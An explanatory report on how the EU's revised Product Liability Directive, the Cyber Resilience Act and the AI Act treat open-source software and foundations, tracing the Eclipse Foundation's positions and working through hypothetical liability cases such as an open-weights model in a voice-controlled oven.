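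The German parliament passed its new product liability law in October 2026, having scheduled the vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The law keeps the exception for open-source software developed or supplied outside a business activity, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*.

Austria is behind schedule in implementing the directive. Its draft law was open for consultation until 12 November, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A directive binds member states, and people generally cannot rely on it directly in a claim against a private company. Until Austria passes its law, an injured person there may have to rely on existing national rules, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

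## How did liability connect to the foundation's positions on the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act?

Milinkovich had warned of the same danger in the draft CRA before he wrote about the liability proposal. The Eclipse Foundation (2023) left liability out of its January post on the CRA because it had not yet analysed it. Milinkovich addressed it on 23 February in the Eclipse Foundation's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). He described a "social contract" behind open source, in which producers give software away for any purpose but accept no liability for its use, while companies that build a business on the software are accountable to their paying customers. He thought the CRA would break this arrangement by imposing liability that producers could not avoid.

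His argument was partly about money. Open source makes up an estimated 80 to 90% of most modern software, but the companies and governments that use it, rather than the projects, have the funds to secure it. A business will usually accept new rules to keep selling in Europe, but a project that earns nothing from its European users doesn't have that incentive.

Milinkovich predicted four consequences, which he called hypothetical:

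- Producers outside Europe would announce that nobody may use their code there. European companies would then stop building on platforms such as Linux and Kubernetes.
- Small European projects would close and take their code offline. The Eclipse Foundation would have to buy a very large insurance policy to protect itself, its directors and its officers.
- Package repositories such as Maven Central, npm and PyPI, from which developers download components, would cut off the EU rather than accept liability as distributors.
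- European companies would contribute less to open-source projects, because contributing would no longer carry a low legal risk.

A ban on European use would have been an awkward remedy, because a project with such a ban in its licence would no longer be open source.

### The correction of March 2023

In the Eclipse Foundation's 10 March post on the liability proposal, Milinkovich wrote that he had blamed the wrong law. The CRA would determine who is responsible for the quality of software, particularly its security, while the liability directive would determine who has to compensate people harmed by defects.

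If a security flaw lets a stranger take control of an internet-connected heater, national authorities can act against the manufacturer under the CRA even if the flaw has hurt nobody. Under the liability directive, the manufacturer has to compensate a victim only if the flaw causes harm, such as a fire.

The correction also weakened two of the February predictions, though Milinkovich did not say so. After reading the liability proposal, he could not think of a case where Maven Central would be liable, so repositories had little reason to cut off Europe. He also thought, wrongly, that foundations outside Europe would escape liability, but they would still be hard to sue, which gave them less reason to ban European use.

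The prediction about European projects fitted the liability proposal better, because those projects would have been the easiest to sue. The prediction about corporate contributors depended on whether a company that writes part of a program counts as its manufacturer, which the proposal did not settle.

### The open letter and the CRA agreement

In April the Eclipse Foundation (2023) released an open letter about the CRA from twelve organisations, including the Open Source Initiative and Linux Foundation Europe. The signatories argued that lawmakers were about to regulate more than 70% of the software in Europe without consulting its developers in any depth. They asked the Parliament and the member states to recognise what is distinctive about open source, consult its community, allow for its varied development practices and set up a permanent dialogue. They proposed no legislative wording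 and did not mention the liability proposal, which Milinkovich had described five weeks earlier as the real threat to the social contract.

On 19 December Milinkovich welcomed the political agreement on the CRA in the Eclipse Foundation's *Good News on the Cyber Resilience Act*. He wrote that the revised law largely excluded open-source projects, foundations and package repositories, and credited the work that the foundation and many other organisations had done with policymakers. He still expected the CRA to affect projects, because companies that build products on open-source code would have to meet its requirements and would want the projects' help. He guessed, optimistically, that these companies would start to pay for some of that work.

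Milinkovich did not mention the agreement on the liability directive, which negotiators had reached five days before, so his praise for the CRA agreement cannot be taken as the foundation's view of the directive. Nor does the omission prove that the foundation had lost interest in liability, since his post was about the CRA.

### Two tests for commercial activity

The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and the revised Product Liability Directive on 23 October 2024, and both depend on whether someone supplies software in the course of a commercial activity. The CRA's preamble explains commercial activity in much more detail than the directive's. Under recital 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), supplying open-source software is not commercial if its manufacturer does not monetise it. Recital 14 of the liability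 directive, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), contains no such general test.

| Feature of the project | CRA | Final directive |
|---|---|---|
| Charges for the software | Commercial | Commercial |
| Charges for technical support | May be commercial if the charge does more than recover costs | No rule |
| Accepts donations | May be commercial if they exceed costs, but not without an intention to make a profit | No rule |
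| Receives money or code from manufacturers | Not commercial for that reason alone | No rule |
| Publishes regular releases | Not commercial for that reason alone | No rule |
| Belongs to a non-profit | Not commercial if all earnings after costs serve non-profit aims | Not commercial "in principle" |

In January 2023, the foundation assumed that its projects were commercial, partly because they had business backing, paid developers and regular releases. Under the CRA's recitals, these are not enough on their own to make a project commercial.

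The foundation could ask a court to read the liability directive the same way, since the two laws define supply on the market in almost the same words. A claimant would reply that recital 18's explanation applies only "for the purposes of this Regulation", and that lawmakers could have included the same detail in the liability directive if they had wanted to. The foundation's argument seems reasonable, but a court could reject it.

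The CRA also has a category for organisations like the foundation, called open-source software stewards. A steward gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable, but does not place it on the market itself. Hosting code and governing projects both count as support. According to the European Commission, a steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report serious incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The authorities cannot fine it for breaking these rules.

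The liability directive has no middle category like the CRA's steward between full no-fault liability and exclusion. Being a steward under the CRA does not make a foundation immune from claims, though it may help to show that the foundation supplies software non-commercially.

### How a breach of the CRA helps a claimant

The CRA can still affect who wins a liability case, through two rules that the final directive kept from the proposal. Article 7(2)(f) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires courts to consider cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective. The more powerful rule, Article 10(2)(b), requires courts to presume that a product is defective when it breaks a mandatory safety requirement.

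Suppose that in 2028 BigCo releases a new version of Wizbang that still contains the Log4Shell vulnerability, and an attacker exploits it to destroy a consumer's photographs. The CRA requires manufacturers to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If the consumer proves that BigCo broke this rule, and the court accepts that the rule is meant to prevent such losses, the court presumes that Wizbang was defective. If data loss is a typical result of the defect, the court also presumes under Article 10(3) that the defect caused the loss. BigCo can rebut either presumption, for example by proving that the consumer's disk had failed before the attack.

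Not every breach would help the consumer. Incomplete paperwork under the CRA would probably not trigger the presumption, because it does not cause the loss of photographs. According to recital 34, a recall does not trigger it either, although a court can take the recall into account.

The CRA's main obligations apply only from 11 December 2027, about a year after the new liability rules take effect. During that year, a claimant can still argue that a vulnerability made a product defective, but cannot rely on a breach of those obligations. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, but failing to report is a fault in the company's conduct, so it may not count as a breach of a product safety requirement.

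A foundation outside the liability directive does not face these presumptions. Even if a court decided that a CRA steward was acting commercially under the directive, a claimant would find it hard to use the CRA against the steward, because the presumption depends on a requirement that the product itself must meet, and a steward's duties concern its policies and reports.

### The Commission's CRA guidance

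In July 2026 the Commission published non-binding guidance on applying the CRA, including to open-source software, according to its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that paid support, training, sponsorship and voluntary donations do not automatically make a project commercial if the software remains freely available. This favours charities such as NLnet Labs.

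The charity cannot simply rely on the same guidance if someone sues it under the liability directive. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) states that the guidance "is not applicable to other EU laws". A court might still find the guidance's account of commercial activity persuasive, but would have no duty to follow it.

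In the draft, the Commission treats all downloadable copies of a version as placed on the market when the manufacturer first offers that version. If the revised liability directive worked the same way, a program released in November 2026 would remain under the 1985 directive even for someone who downloaded it in 2027. But the draft concerns only the CRA, so it does not settle whether the revised directive works that way.

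The guidance can affect liability indirectly. It may help a court decide whether a manufacturer complied with the CRA, and therefore whether to presume a defect. It also explains when a change to a product is a "substantial modification". Under the liability directive, a company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as a manufacturer. Article 4(18) of the directive uses the definition of "substantial" in EU safety rules where one exists, so the CRA's definition can determine whether a company that adapts a program is liable for it.

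The foundation has focused on helping people comply with the CRA. In *The Cyber Resilience Act is Here* (Eclipse Foundation, 2024), Milinkovich described the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group, which brings together open-source foundations, small businesses and larger companies. The group offers training, develops security practices that could become formal specifications, works with regulators and standards bodies, and runs events for developers. Loungou's *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare for the EU* (2026) announced free tools that help organisations identify the components in their software and deal with vulnerabilities. Milinkovich presented the group's work as preparation for the CRA, not as protection from claims, but a manufacturer that finds and repairs a vulnerable component is less likely to harm anyone, and less likely to face a presumption of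 defect if it does.

### Open-source exemptions in the AI Act

Because the liability directive treats AI systems as software, an AI developer can rely on the same open-source exclusion as any other software developer. The AI Act has its own exemptions, which depend mainly on the licence, what the developer publishes and the level of risk.

The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are prohibited or high-risk, interact directly with people, or show them AI-generated content. The law firm Orrick concluded in *The EU AI Act* (2024) that these exceptions leave the exemption with little practical effect.

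A different exemption covers general-purpose AI models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. A model qualifies if its licence lets people use, change and share it, and its provider publishes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and information about its design and use. The provider then does not have to draw up technical documentation or prepare information for companies that build the model into their systems. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Models that pose a systemic risk do not qualify.

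Suppose a non-profit publishes the weights of a general-purpose AI model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them. The non-profit charges nothing and collects no personal data. A company builds the model into a voice-controlled oven. The model misclassifies a conversation as a command and turns the oven on, starting a fire that damages the owner's kitchen.

The oven company is liable under the directive because it chose to build in the defective component. It cannot avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour, since under recital 32 a manufacturer remains liable for a product designed so that it can develop unexpected behaviour. The owner might not have to explain how the model works, because a court could treat an oven that turns itself on as an obvious malfunction and presume a defect.

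The non-profit is probably not liable under the directive. However, recital 14 describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, and does not mention weights. If the non-profit kept its training code secret, the owner could argue that the model was not open source. The non-profit could then use the Article 11 defence that it did not place its product on the market, but it would have to prove this and could not rely on what recital 14 says about non-profits.

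The AI Act could still impose duties on the non-profit if publishing the model counts as placing it on the market under that law. The non-profit could then have to publish a summary of its training data while owing the oven's owner nothing under the liability directive. The oven company is liable for the model, but the non-profit does not have to prepare information for the company, which can still study the published weights and documentation.

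Conversely, a company that gives away a simple AI program for sorting photographs to promote a paid version may have few or no duties under the AI Act, because the program poses little risk. But the company is probably acting commercially, so it would be liable under the directive if the program destroyed a customer's photographs.

The AI Act and the liability directive can also treat the same licence differently. Orrick reported that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models allow open-source licences to include reasonable "safety-oriented" restrictions. A model whose licence forbids certain medical uses might therefore keep its AI Act exemption. But it might not count as open source under the liability directive, because recital 14 requires a licence that lets anyone freely run and change the software.

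inno3's *Open Source and AI* also concludes that one law can exempt a developer whom another covers. However, it describes the liability directive as requiring software to be both free of charge and non-commercial. Article 2(2) contains no separate requirement that the software be free of charge, although charging for it makes the supply commercial.

### The foundation's position on AI

*The Open Source Initiative and the Eclipse Foundation to Collaborate* (Harris, 2024) announced in November 2024 that the two organisations had agreed to share information about AI regulation, present open-source principles to policymakers together, and promote clear definitions of open-source AI. Milinkovich said that no issue was more pressing for the open-source community than "the regulatory recognition of open source AI systems". A shared definition could matter for liability, given the uncertainty about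 weights and restricted licences, but the announcement mentions neither liability nor the AI Act by name.

No known statement by the foundation connects liability to the AI Act. The closest is the March 2023 post, in which Milinkovich noted that the proposal extended the definition of a product to AI. He also quoted the draft recital that refers to the AI Act and treats AI providers as manufacturers, but he commented only on what the recital meant for software.

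### The dispute over separate AI liability rules

The Commission had also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, which would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and wanted a law that also covered how companies test and develop AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that parts of it were not yet in force.

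Van Sparrentak's comparison understates the existing law. The new product liability rules cover a defective AI product that burns down someone's house much as they cover a defective charger. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under those rules, so separate rules could add most in these areas. Kokalari's answer has a different weakness, because the AI Act sets duties for developers but does not give injured people a general right to compensation.

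New AI liability rules could also affect non-commercial open-source developers, because Article 2(2) does not protect them from claims based on fault. If the EU made those claims easier to prove, the non-profit in the oven example could be more likely to have to pay, unless lawmakers wrote a new exclusion for open source.
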